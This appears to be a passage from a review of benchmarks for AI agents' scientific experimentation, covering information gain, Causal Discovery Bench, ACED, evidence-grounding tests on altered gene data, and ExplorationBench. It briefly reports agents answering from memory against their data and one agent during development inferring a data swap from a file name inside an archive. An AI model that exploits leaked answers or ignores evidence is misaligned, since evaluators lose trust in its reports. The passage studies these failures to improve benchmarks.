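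Suppose the guess is "even numbers in increasing order" and the true rule is "numbers in increasing order". Testing 2-4-10 can't refute the guess, but testing 1-2-3 does, because it fits the rule but not the guess. If the guess and the true rule are swapped, 1-2-3 is compatible with the guess but still refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use mostly broad rules to limit it.

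Among the eleven models they tested, all from 2024 and 2025, those with higher ratios tended to find more rules. But when the researchers switched on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Computing the ratio also requires a language model to translate each guess into code, so it is not purely programmatic.

### Expected information gain

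None of these counts measures how much an agent could expect to learn from an experiment. Expected information gain does. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces it to a 1956 paper by Lindley. It starts from a list of hypotheses and a probability p for each. The uncertainty is the entropy, in bits:

H = −sum of (p × log2 p)

For N equally likely hypotheses, this is simply log2 N. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

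gain = H(before) − sum over possible results of (probability of the result × H(after that result))

Suppose exactly one of eight genes is faulty and all eight are equally likely to be the faulty one, so H = 3 bits. If an experiment shows whether the fault is among four of the genes, four hypotheses remain either way, so the entropy falls to 2 bits and the gain is 1 bit. If an experiment tests a single gene, there is a 1/8 chance of finding the fault and a 7/8 chance of being left with seven hypotheses, whose entropy is log2 7 = 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the gain is 0.54 bits.

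An agent that tests one gene and happens to pick the faulty one learns all 3 bits. The program still scores that test at 0.54 bits, because expected gain measures the quality of the choice, not the luck of the result. An evaluator can divide each experiment's gain by the best gain available at that point. For a yes-or-no result, the best gain is often below 1 bit. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, for example, no single yes-or-no question can gain more than 0.53 bits. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* scores agents' questions this way in a version of the game Battleship, and its planning method brought the gain to 94.2% of the maximum possible with noisy answers.

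GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, used information gain to analyse a game from developmental psychology. The agent puts objects, some of which are "blickets", on a machine and watches whether a light comes on. Under an OR rule, any blicket turns on the light, and under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on the machine. With eight objects, there are 2⁸ × 2 = 512 hypotheses about which objects are blickets and which rule applies. Across combinations of model, prompt and rule, the information gained over a whole run had a rank correlation of 0.76 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the number of different arrangements the agent tried. The models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's early reasoning model, are now very old, but information gain may well remain more closely correlated with accuracy in newer ones.

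The measure depends on which hypotheses the evaluator lists. Suppose an agent has put A and B on the machine separately, and the light stayed off both times. An evaluator who lists only OR rules will conclude that neither is a blicket, so testing them together has a gain of 0. An evaluator who also lists the AND rule with A and B as the blickets still has two possible hypotheses. If they are equally likely, the same test has a gain of 1 bit.

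In continuous systems, the list consists of families of formulas. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits the information gained from an experiment into information about which family is right and information about the numbers within each family. For the two feeding formulas from an earlier section, a measurement at a food supply of 20 would mostly help choose between the families, while another at 1 would only help pin down the numbers. An experiment that could show that both formulas are wrong gets no credit for this unless the evaluator has listed a third.

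The information gained from a test also depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. Suppose the agent notices that the symptoms are typical of gene 1, so it gives that gene a probability of 1/2 and the other seven 1/14 each. By these probabilities, testing gene 1 alone gains 1 bit, and testing any group of four gains 0.86. The evaluator gives all eight genes equal probability, so by its calculation testing gene 1 gains 0.54 bits and testing a group of four gains 1. An agent that tests gene 1 therefore makes the best choice given its beliefs but looks inefficient to the evaluator. If the designer's generator picks the faulty gene at random, the symptoms are a false clue, but the agent can't know this unless someone tells it.

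The simplest remedy is to tell the agent how the generator chooses. Otherwise, an evaluator can calculate the gain under several reasonable sets of probabilities and see whether the ranking of agents changes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the same belief model to calculate the information gained by every strategy, so the scores differ only because of the experiments. This makes the comparison fair, but any mistake in the belief model affects all the scores. In BoxingGym, the simulator supplies the probabilities, and Gandhi and colleagues note that the measure assumes these probabilities are right.

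The information gain also does not account for the price of each experiment. If testing one gene costs 1 credit and testing four together costs 3, the single test gives more information per credit (0.54 bits compared with 0.33).

### Causal Discovery Bench

Liu and colleagues apply many of these ideas in Causal Discovery Bench, in which an agent must find the direct causes of an outcome Y and estimate the size of each effect. The setting resembles an online A/B test on a large population. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise:

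value of j = sum over direct causes i of ((a_ij + d_ij) × value of i) + e_j

Here a_ij is the average effect of i on j, d_ij is an individual's deviation from that average, and e_j is that individual's noise. The deviations and noise stay the same whenever the agent samples that individual again. The agent can see all the variables, which have random strings as names, but may be able to set only some.

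The agent can spend its budget on observations or experiments, and experiments use more of it per individual. In an experiment, the agent chooses which variables to set, two settings to compare and a sample size. Liu and colleagues calculate how much budget a competent strategy would need to narrow down the candidate causes by observing the system, then run one controlled experiment of adequate size on each that remains. The default budget is five times this amount. Their reference solver, which tests every candidate, found the exact set of causes in 299 of 300 trials at the default budget and in 60 of 300 at a fifth of it.

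The study has 3,802 runs with 13 models from five companies:

- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without thinking (which counts as two models), Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra
- **Google:** Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview
- **DeepSeek:** V4 Pro
- **Alibaba:** Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max

Newer versions have replaced GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both recent flagships. Sonnet 4.6, which Liu and colleagues used for most of their detailed tests of why agents fail, is several versions behind.

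A program computes 40 measures for each fully scored run, in seven families:

| Family | Measures |
|---|---|
| Which causes the agent found | 9 |
| Accuracy of the estimated effects | 2 |
| The state of the evidence behind each error | 6 |
| Which experiments the agent ran | 11 |
| Sample sizes | 2 |
| Repetition and stability | 5 |
| Use of resources | 5 |

Four of the 40 add nothing, because two never vary in these runs and two duplicate other measures.

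The third family matters most for explaining failures. For every candidate that the agent got wrong, the program checks whether the agent never tested it, tested it only without control, used too few samples, left the evidence unresolved or misread adequate evidence. In the example with A to D, the error about D comes from never testing it and the error about A comes from testing it without control. Liu and colleagues relate these errors to four abilities, which they say the task requires in order:

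1. designing an experiment that isolates a direct effect
2. testing every candidate
3. buying enough samples for each test
4. resolving conflicting evidence

By this measure, 94.5% of the errors happened because the agent drew a conclusion before collecting enough evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at designing experiments, not at interpreting them.

Six of the models attempted the same 15 problems. Two did about ten controlled experiments per run, and the other four did at most one. The number of controlled experiments separated the strong models from the weak ones more clearly than any other measure. The two weakest models settled only 2% and 5% of the candidates by experiment but still named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of their runs. An outcome score alone would not have shown how little experimental evidence they had. They may not have been guessing,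 because an agent can also identify direct causes in this benchmark by analysing observations.

Liu and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the agents:

| Change | Runs with exactly the right causes | Controlled experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times the budget | from 17% to 78% | from none to at least one in 15% of runs |
| A limit on samples per purchase | from 21% to 64% | from 22% to 73% of runs |
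| A written five-step procedure, for three models | 87%, 73% and 40% with the procedure | from none to 2.7–4.5 per run |

More money mainly led the agent to test more candidates. The share of errors about untested candidates fell from 90% to 0%, and the share from uncontrolled tests rose from 6% to 81%, although only 16 errors remained at the top budget. This doesn't fit very well with a strict order in which agents learn to run controlled tests before they learn to test all the candidates, since this agent mastered testing all the candidates first.

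The five-step procedure got three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted. None of them matched GPT-6 Astra, which runs such experiments unprompted and got every problem right. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can supply the behaviour but not the ability. That seems too strong, because two other models that run controlled experiments unprompted scored only 60% and 53%, lower than two of the three models that followed the procedure.

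### Testing the 94.5% figure

The program attributes each error to the earliest thing that went wrong. It can attribute an error to misread evidence only if the agent first collected adequate evidence, so the method is inherently biased towards finding design failures.

Suppose an agent properly tests 10 of 100 candidates, but then ignores its data and judges all 100 by coin toss. It will get about 5 of those 10 wrong and about 45 of the other 90. The program then attributes 45 of the 50 errors, or 90%, to missing evidence, even though the agent can't interpret evidence. For such an agent, the percentage reflects only the share of candidates that lacked good evidence.

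The share of properly tested candidates that the agent got wrong would be a more useful figure. It is 50% for the coin-tossing agent and would be close to zero for an agent that interprets evidence well, whereas the 94.5% figure is compatible with either agent.

The program also does not count evidence from observations. If an agent analyses observations, never runs an experiment on a candidate and then misreads the analysis, the program records that it never tested the candidate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters because agents with basic statistical tools did at least as well on the ordinary budget as agents without tools on 125 times that budget, mainly by using observations, which use little of the budget.

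The same problem affects another of their tests. They told Sonnet 4.6 which variables were the direct causes and asked only for the size of each effect. The model did no controlled experiments in any of the 15 runs, which they describe as a fundamental limitation. But an agent that already knows the direct causes can estimate all the effects by fitting a regression to observations, which take fewer resources than experiments, so avoiding experiments may have been a good decision.

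Some results suggest that the program detects real differences. Uncontrolled tests account for 44% of errors in systems where some variables act through others, but only 1% in systems where none do. This is roughly as expected, because leaving the other variables free is misleading only when the candidate acts through them.

### The supplied-evidence comparison

Causal Discovery Bench includes one comparison that doesn't depend on attributing errors this way. In 15 problems, Liu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a set of observations and one ready-made experiment on each candidate cause. The agent found exactly the right causes in 14 problems when the experiments held all other candidates fixed, and in 9 when they let the others vary. Both versions provided the same amount of data, and the agent could obtain more in either.

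The first result is good evidence that Sonnet 4.6 can interpret a clean set of controlled experiments, so an inability to interpret them can't explain most of its failures. Its average error for the effects of causes it identified correctly also rose from 0.11 to 0.32 when it had to design its own experiments.

The difference between 14 and 9 is harder to interpret. Both versions used the same 15 problems, so the agent solved at least five of them only with controlled evidence. Even if no problem had the opposite result, all five would favor the same version by chance about 6% of the time.

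The uncontrolled version also partly tests how well the agent interprets data. As with system P earlier, uncontrolled tests of every candidate are in principle enough to work out the direct effects in a linear system, provided the data include the other variables, as they normally do in this benchmark. Noise makes this harder in practice. Some of the agent's six failures may still come from not doing this analysis, and others from poor experimental design, since the agent could have run controlled experiments. The comparison can't distinguish between these two causes.

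Other studies suggest that giving a model experiments, rather than letting it choose them, affects more than the quality of its evidence. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o did worse when it received the data from experiments than when it planned the same experiments itself. If the same is true of Sonnet 4.6, its score of 14 out of 15 is more impressive. But *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) found that language models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own interventions. In CausaLab, giving GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions raised its prediction accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 90% but made its causal graphs worse.

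The supplied-evidence comparison supports only the claim that one older model usually draws the right conclusion from clean controlled experiments, which is narrower than the 94.5% figure suggests. The comparison would show much more if it were repeated with several models and included a third version in which each agent designs its own experiments for the same problems.

### Tracing how far an agent got

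Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, use the log in a different way. In their repair tasks, an agent has 15 experiments to fix a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, with about 25 controls. Some of the controls are "levers" that act on the hidden cause of the problem. The evaluator grades every setting the agent tries as if it were the final recommendation, so the log shows whether the agent ever tried a fix that works. These are the percentages of runs that reached each point for four of the 12 models:

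| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a lever by itself | 94 | 59 | 67 | 57 |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89 | 44 | 63 | 54 |
| Tried a working fix | 50 | 39 | 33 | 6 |
| Recommended a working fix | 50 | 39 | 33 | 2 |
| Also explained the cause | 41 | 17 | 11 | 2 |

Across all models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Most failures therefore happened before the agent had tried one, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. But recognizing a fix that has just worked is easy. Choosing what to try next also requires interpreting earlier results, and an agent that misinterprets them will seem, from the log, to be bad at designing experiments. Chen and colleagues warn that these milestones do not show why a run failed.

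Their other set of tasks, in which the agent answers specific causal questions, comes closer to measuring interpretation separately. A language model labels whether the agent obtained strong evidence for the right answer, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 85% of the turns both checked. When one agent design ran without a turn limit, it answered correctly in 91% of the runs where it obtained strong evidence, but a third of the failed runs also contained strong evidence.

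These two figures can both be true. Suppose 70 of 100 runs obtain strong evidence and 64 of those (91%) succeed. If 12 of the other 30 runs fail, there are 18 failures, and 6 of them (a third) had strong evidence. The success rate measures how reliably agents use strong evidence, and the share of failures measures how much of the remaining failure comes from not using it. Reporting both avoids the problem with the 94.5% figure.

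Limited memory can also look like poor experimental design. In the repair tasks, the agent sees only the latest result and its own notes on each turn. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the full history instead, the share of systems that it both repaired and explained correctly rose from 41% to 56%.

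## Re-running the agent with changed evidence or supplied experiments

An agent's log shows which evidence it collected, but not whether its answer depended on that evidence. In one test, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset, then asked an agent which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1, the correct answer, was missing from the data. It chose PECAM1 anyway, calling it "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

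This agent explained what it had done, but another might give the same answer without explanation. An evaluator can test whether an answer depends on the data the agent was given, a property called evidence grounding, by rerunning the agent on changed data. If the answer is grounded, it should change too. An evaluator can also rerun an agent with experiments already chosen for it, which helps separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at learning from them.

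### What a single run leaves open

Zhang and Li prove that no score computed from a single run can establish evidence grounding, because any run could have come from an agent that uses the evidence or from one that ignores it. For example, two agents might both load the data, compute each gene's average activity in endothelial cells, and print the same table with PECAM1 at the top. The first agent answers with whichever gene is at the top of the table, while the second always answers PECAM1. Their logs and answers are identical on the original data, so any grader that sees only this run must give them the same score. If someone swaps the values of PECAM1 and another gene, only the first agent changes its answer.

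The proof applies to every run, because one can always imagine an agent like the second one. But it rules out only certainty and doesn't show how likely such an agent is. Suppose a hidden system has 20 genes and the designer's generator picks the faulty one at random. An agent that always names the same gene will be right in about one instance out of 20. Even one correct answer is therefore fair evidence that the agent used its data, and 16 correct answers out of 20 would be practically impossible by luck.

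When the truth is random, each new instance does the work of a changed dataset, since the task stays the same while the data and the right answer differ. Suppose the agent uses its data in a share g of instances and guesses in the rest, with a chance b of being right. Its expected accuracy a is at most g + (1 − g)b, so

g ≥ (a − b) / (1 − b)

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.05, the agent must have used its data in at least 79% of instances. The formula assumes that the agent doesn't know which of its guesses will be right. This is a safe assumption when the truth is random, but not when it is a published fact. An agent that scores 95% with data and 83% without may ignore the data on the questions it can already answer, in which case the data need to matter for only 12% of the questions.

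The designer still has to measure b, because correct answers can be easy to guess even when a program generates them. In ACED's question-answering tasks, a program builds the hidden causal model and computes the answers. Chen and colleagues also ran the language models without any data, and Llama 3.3 70B still got 38% of the core tasks right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58%.

Success with invented systems also doesn't show that an agent will follow its data when they contradict something it learned in training. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* that a newly generated orbit can still follow a law known for centuries. The study therefore pairs familiar physical laws with altered versions. In one altered world, drag grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1. One agent estimated an exponent of about 1.54 in its own analysis but submitted ordinary linear drag because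 that law was simpler. The laws submitted in all five runs with altered drag, including this one, passed the prediction tests, but only one had the true exponent. Chauhan had graded only 22 of the 60 planned runs, and just two of those 22 used familiar laws, so it is too early to say how often familiarity causes such mistakes.

### Three altered versions of each dataset

Zhang and Li started from a benchmark of 193 multiple-choice questions about published studies of gene activity in individual cells. Only 22 of the questions could be settled by computing one statistic from the supplied data, and for four of those, the data didn't support the benchmark's own answer. For each of the remaining 18 questions, the researchers fixed the statistic in advance and made three new versions of the data:

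- The **null version** changes only the order of cells and genes and some labels, so the answer should stay the same.
- The **withdrawal version** removes the evidence for the correct answer, so the agent should change its answer or say that the data can't settle the question.
- The **flip version** makes the data support a different option, so the agent should switch to that option.

They then recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also had to remove traces of the edits, because during development one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. They now run every version, including the original, through the same cleaning program.

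For the endothelial question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. Zhang and Li ran five models three times each and a sixth agent, Biomni, once:

| Version | Change to the data | Right response | Answers in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Null | New order and labels | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
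| Withdrawal | PECAM1 deleted | Change the answer or report that the data can't settle it | 16 PECAM1, of which 3 reported the problem |
| Flip | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | 5 PAX7, 11 PECAM1 |

Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent also reports when the evidence is missing and changes its answer to match flipped evidence. On this question, only the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs met both conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16 (19%), while ordinary accuracy was 100%. In two GPT-5.6 Terra runs, the agent changed its answer to match the flipped evidence but did not report the missing evidence. It may have chosen PECAM1 by elimination, since the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types.

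These are the results for all 18 questions:

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with data, 83% without data and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. Random variation between runs explains little of the drop, because two runs on the same data gave the same answer 98% of the time. Haiku has the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but part of its lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't mention that the evidence was missing. If only explicit reports of missing evidence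 count, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

### Whether the agents were wrong to keep their answers

An agent might fail to follow a flip because it can't analyse the data or because it trusts its memory more. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the questions. These are the averages for the Claude models:

| | Names shown | Names hidden |
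|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

When the names were hidden, the agents did almost as well as before if they had data, but little better than chance if they didn't. They could clearly do the analysis, but recognizable names made them less likely to act on it. As in PhysGym, hiding the names may also have removed useful clues, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

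Refusing to follow a flip can be good judgement. In one flip version, the researchers moved the activity of RHO, the gene for a light-sensitive protein, from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. Sonnet noticed the conflict with known biology, concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. Sonnet was right to distrust the column, but its answer still counts as ungrounded. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when the altered data looked biologically ordinary, as with a change in the proportions of cell types, agents followed the flip only 67% of the time.

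The wording of the questions is also a problem. Agents were asked which marker "was used" to identify endothelial cells in human tendon. Deleting PECAM1 from a file doesn't change what the original researchers used, so PECAM1 is still a true answer. The 41% figure therefore measures how often answers depended on the supplied data, not how often the agents reasoned well. Designers who want to test reasoning from data should ask what the supplied data show.

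Tests that withdraw evidence should also let the agent say that it can't tell. When Zhang and Li added an option to say that the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never on the original data. The credit they received for the old answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. The models could still reach the old answer by elimination, because a withdrawal removes the evidence for that answer but leaves the evidence against the other options.

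### Graders that reward the old answer

On the flip versions, the benchmark's own score usually ranked runs in the wrong order. A run that followed the flip had only an 11% chance of scoring higher than one that did not, counting a tie as half. This is almost unavoidable with an exact-match grader that still uses the old answer key. But a language-model judge that read a condensed log of each run did about as badly, at 12%.

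This test is hard on the judge because the researchers gave it the old answer as the reference and didn't tell it that the data might have changed. But real benchmarks also give judges a fixed answer, and the judge could see that the agent's analysis contradicted the reference. When the researchers told the judge to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support, the figure rose to 82%. In their own reports after a flip, agents that switched answers said the data fully supported their answer in 84% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that kept the old one.

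Re-running an agent on changed data can also reveal good work that a benchmark scores as zero. In a synthetic genetics problem, Opus 5.5 had to estimate the difference between two groups. It answered 1.87 when the true value was 2.40, and −1.87 after the researchers swapped the groups, which made the true value −2.40. Both answers were outside the permitted tolerance, so Opus got the same score as an agent that had ignored the swap. The change of sign shows that its estimate came from the data, even though it was inaccurate.

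### Hiding or shuffling experimental results

An evaluator can change the results that an agent receives from the experiments it chooses. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had agents search for genes that affect a given cell trait, testing 128 genes in each of five rounds. In a second set of runs, they randomly reassigned the results among the genes. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with the real results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones. On another, the averages were 78.8 and 79.4. Its choices evidently came from what it already knew about genes, with almost no contribution from the experiments.

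That model is now very old, and newer ones do use their results. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) ran 800 experiments on a similar task and found that agents with access to results made 53.4% more discoveries than those relying on prior knowledge alone. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) let language models see which genes they had already tested but hid which tests had succeeded. Every model did worse without that information, although a small network trained for the task gained much more from the results than the language models did.

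To measure how much an agent gains from its experiments, it is better to hide the results than to shuffle them. Shuffled results are false, so an agent that trusts them may do worse than it would with no results at all. Shuffling is better for checking whether the agent pays attention to the results, because it should lower the performance of any agent that does.

A third option is to hide what the task is about and leave the results unchanged. In *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (2026), hiding the task names, descriptions and reference compounds lowered scores on all 23 tasks. One of the largest drops was on a task to design molecules that act on the dopamine D2 receptor. An agent that recognizes this target can submit a known drug and then try small variations, so it never has to discover a suitable molecule from feedback. Even without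 these clues, the agents still searched usefully on some tasks.

A discovery system's conclusions can be grounded in data even if its language model guesses from memory. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) tests a system on deliberately altered data. As the run went on, the language model increasingly proposed hypotheses from its own knowledge. The system checked each hypothesis against held-out data and rejected most of them. The hypotheses that survived matched the altered data.

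### Two worlds with a misleading manual

In all the studies above, researchers altered real data or hid parts of a real task. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two invented systems whose rules contradict what models have learned. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 rules to discover. AlienLogic is a system for writing formal proofs with 24 altered rules, one of which lets a proof cite each premise only once. Each system comes with a manual that describes the ordinary rules, so the manual is wrong wherever the system departs from them.

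In AlienCode, the language silently changes every whole number in a program by combining its binary digits with those of 27 (an operation called XOR), so a program written to print 100 prints 127. The command PLUCK takes an item from a list, and the manual wrongly states that it counts positions from zero. Suppose the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and an agent asks for positions 0, 1, 2 and −1, where −1 normally means the last item. If the manual were right, the results would be 1, 2, 3, 4. The language actually counts from one, so each request returns the item one place earlier, and the results are 4, 1, 2, 3. The agent must also allow for the XOR when it writes each position, for example by writing 27 to get 0.

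Each agent first studies a few worked examples. It then explores for four rounds, with up to 12 calls to the system in each. In AlienCode it submits short programs and sees what they print, and in AlienLogic it submits proofs and learns whether the checker accepts them. In the benchmark, these experiments are called probes.

After the worked examples and after every round, the evaluator copies the conversation and switches off the tools in the copy. The agent in the copy lists the rules it believes are true and attempts 70 new tasks, three times each. The evaluator then discards the copy, so the original agent learns nothing from the test. A program runs the submitted code or checks the proofs. Some AlienLogic tasks have no proof within the checker's search limits, and the correct answer to those tasks is to say so.

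Ten systems explored each world three times. In AlienCode, no run scored above 15.7% before exploration. After four rounds, the best runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both since replaced by newer models, reached 89.0% and 88.1%. Scores in AlienLogic started higher because much of ordinary logic still works there. Each system's best run ended between 59.5% and 81.0%.

Performance in one world only weakly predicted performance in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.35. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, tied for third in AlienCode but came last in AlienLogic.

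### Separating choosing, learning and using

To find out where the gains came from, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues ran each system again under other conditions:

| Condition | What happens after the worked examples | AlienCode score |
|---|---|---|
| Own probes | The agent chooses every probe | 67.4% |
| Replayed probes | The agent receives the probes from its own best run, one at a time, with their results | 41.2% |
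| Fixed probes | Every agent receives the same preset probes and results | 5.7% |
| No feedback | The agent gets as many turns to think but no results | 0.5% to 11.0% |
| Rules supplied | The agent receives all the rules and doesn't explore | 53.1% |

The score for own probes is the median of the ten systems' best runs. The other scores are medians of one run per system, except for the no-feedback row, which gives the range. A further control, in which the agent answers immediately, tests whether extra thinking helps without evidence. The extra thinking sometimes made answers worse. Kimi K3 correctly stated 16 AlienCode rules after the worked examples, but only one after four rounds of thinking without feedback.

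Fixed and replayed probes both come with real results and one run per system, so the large gap between them is good evidence that the choice of experiments matters. Replayed probes also beat fixed ones in AlienLogic, by a median of 22.1 points. The shared-method comparison in WhatWorkedBench and the supplied experiments in Causal Discovery Bench serve a similar purpose.

The gap between agents' scores with their own probes and with replayed probes is much less convincing. The world is deterministic, so a replayed probe gives exactly the same result. Nine of the ten systems still scored lower in AlienCode with replayed probes, and the median drop across all ten was 17.4 points. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents benefit from designing experiments themselves, not only from seeing the results.

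But this compares the best of three runs with a single run. An agent's best run probably combined good probes with some luck in interpreting them, and a replay repeats only the probes. If each system's score is instead the average of its three runs, the median with the agent's own probes is 43.0%, almost the same as the 41.2% with replayed probes. This comparison isn't fair either, because the replayed probes come from the best run, not an average one.

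The replays also vary widely. Three Hy4 preview replays of the same probes ended at 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%. In AlienLogic, own and replayed probes gave nearly the same results. To settle the question, researchers would need to replay every run's probes several times and compare the averages.

*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which asks models for scientific hypotheses based on published papers, provides some independent evidence that the process helps. When models were given the same papers they had earlier found themselves, their hypotheses lost to the ones they produced when searching in 60% of comparisons. However, models given the papers had to answer in one step, so the advantage of searching could come partly from having more turns to think.

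In AlienLogic, agents given the rules scored between 95.7% and 100%, far above what any achieved by exploring, so the difficulty lies in finding the rules. In AlienCode, agents given the rules scored between 28.6% and 85.2%, so a low score there may mean that an agent knows the rules but can't program with them. In 26 of 30 cases, agents did better when they received the rules after exploring than when they received them at the start, so exploring also seems to give them useful practice.

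### Stating a rule without being able to use it

The rule lists make it possible to check this within a single run. In AlienCode, agents solved a task 73.4% of the time when they had correctly stated every rule it required, and 34.6% of the time when at least one of those rules was wrong or missing. An agent may fail despite knowing the rules because its program has to be right on every test input. It may also succeed without stating a rule, by copying a pattern that worked in an earlier probe.

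Two of Kimi K3's runs show how much a single rule can matter. Inside a function, AlienCode disguises numbers with 53 instead of 27, and 69 of the 70 tasks require this rule. In one run, which scored 5.7%, Kimi correctly stated 22 of the 31 rules at the end but not this one. To get the last item of a list, it wrote 27 inside a function, intending position 0, but 27 means 46 there, which was beyond the end of the list. In another run, Kimi wrote 53 and got the right item. That run reached 81.0% after the second round, one round before Kimi correctly stated the rule.

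The test score therefore depends heavily on which rules the tasks use. Two rules about positions in lists affect 51 of the 70 tasks. In 12 of the 13 cases where a run's score rose by at least 30 points in one round, the agent first stated one of these two rules correctly in that round. A designer who wants the score to reflect how much of the system an agent knows should spread the rules more evenly across the tasks or report results for each rule.

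Testing after every round also shows when an agent loses knowledge it had gained. Six of the 30 AlienCode runs ended at least three points below an earlier score. In AlienLogic, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized after the first round that one theorem had no proof, because a proof would need to use the same premise twice. It later believed that copying the premise would get around this restriction, and it failed the task in every later test.

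### The best of three runs

The headline score in ExplorationBench is the best final result from a system's three runs. This choice matters because runs of the same system can differ widely. Kimi K3's AlienCode runs ranged from 5.7% to 79.0%. Differences in effort don't explain this range, since every AlienCode run used at least 45 of its 48 calls. Chance in answering the test questions doesn't explain it either, because scores from repeated answers at the same stage of a run had a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points.

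| System, in AlienCode | Best run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% |

When the agents are ranked by their average run instead of their best, Opus drops from first to second, Kimi drops from a tie for third to seventh, and Qwen rises from sixth to third. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues defend the best run as a measure of whether a system can explore successfully at all, and they also publish the other results. The best run is reasonable for that purpose, but it overstates what an agent usually achieves, as in the Albert benchmark.

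The average score across runs is a better guide than the best score to what a user can expect from one run. Here the evaluator picks the best run by its score on the hidden tasks, but a scientist who gets three different theories from an agent has no such score for choosing between them. If the agent could choose its own best run, for example by testing all three theories on new experiments, a designer could fairly score the run it chose.

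Three runs are also too few to measure the average precisely. Kimi's three AlienCode scores have a standard deviation of about 37 points, so the standard error of their average is about 21. Reducing it to 5 points would take around 55 runs. Kimi used about 2 million tokens to explore in its best AlienCode run, and Opus used 11.6 million. The tests use more tokens, since each run includes 1,050 answers (70 tasks × 3 attempts × 5 tests).

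Designers can save some of this money by asking each question once instead of three times and testing only before and after the exploration. That cuts the number of answers from 1,050 to 140 per run and leaves more money for additional runs, which are useful because differences between runs are the main source of uncertainty. But designers would no longer see when during the exploration an agent learned or forgot something.

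Zhang and Li's study took 2,944 runs. Building and checking each altered dataset by hand also took a lot of work, which is one reason the study covers only 22 questions, including the four synthetic problems. With a simulated system, a generator can produce two instances that have the same description but different hidden rules, so the main extra work is running the agent again.

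## What process measures add and when they mislead

Researchers can compute process measures from the log of an agent's first run, whereas running the agent again on altered data costs about as much as the first run did. But process measures are only worth computing if they add something to the outcome and knowledge scores. They might show why an agent failed, predict how well it will do on new tasks, or give it better feedback during training. Some evidence supports each of these uses, though it is weakest for prediction.

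### Finding the cause of a failure

BBQ-Bench, by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, tests whether models can identify 20 hidden functions, half on numbers and half on strings of letters. The model submits inputs, receives the outputs and keeps notes of up to 300 words. After each round it predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs, and a task counts as solved once every prediction is right. Gemini 3 Pro, now outdated, solved 92.5% of the tasks, the most of the ten models tested.

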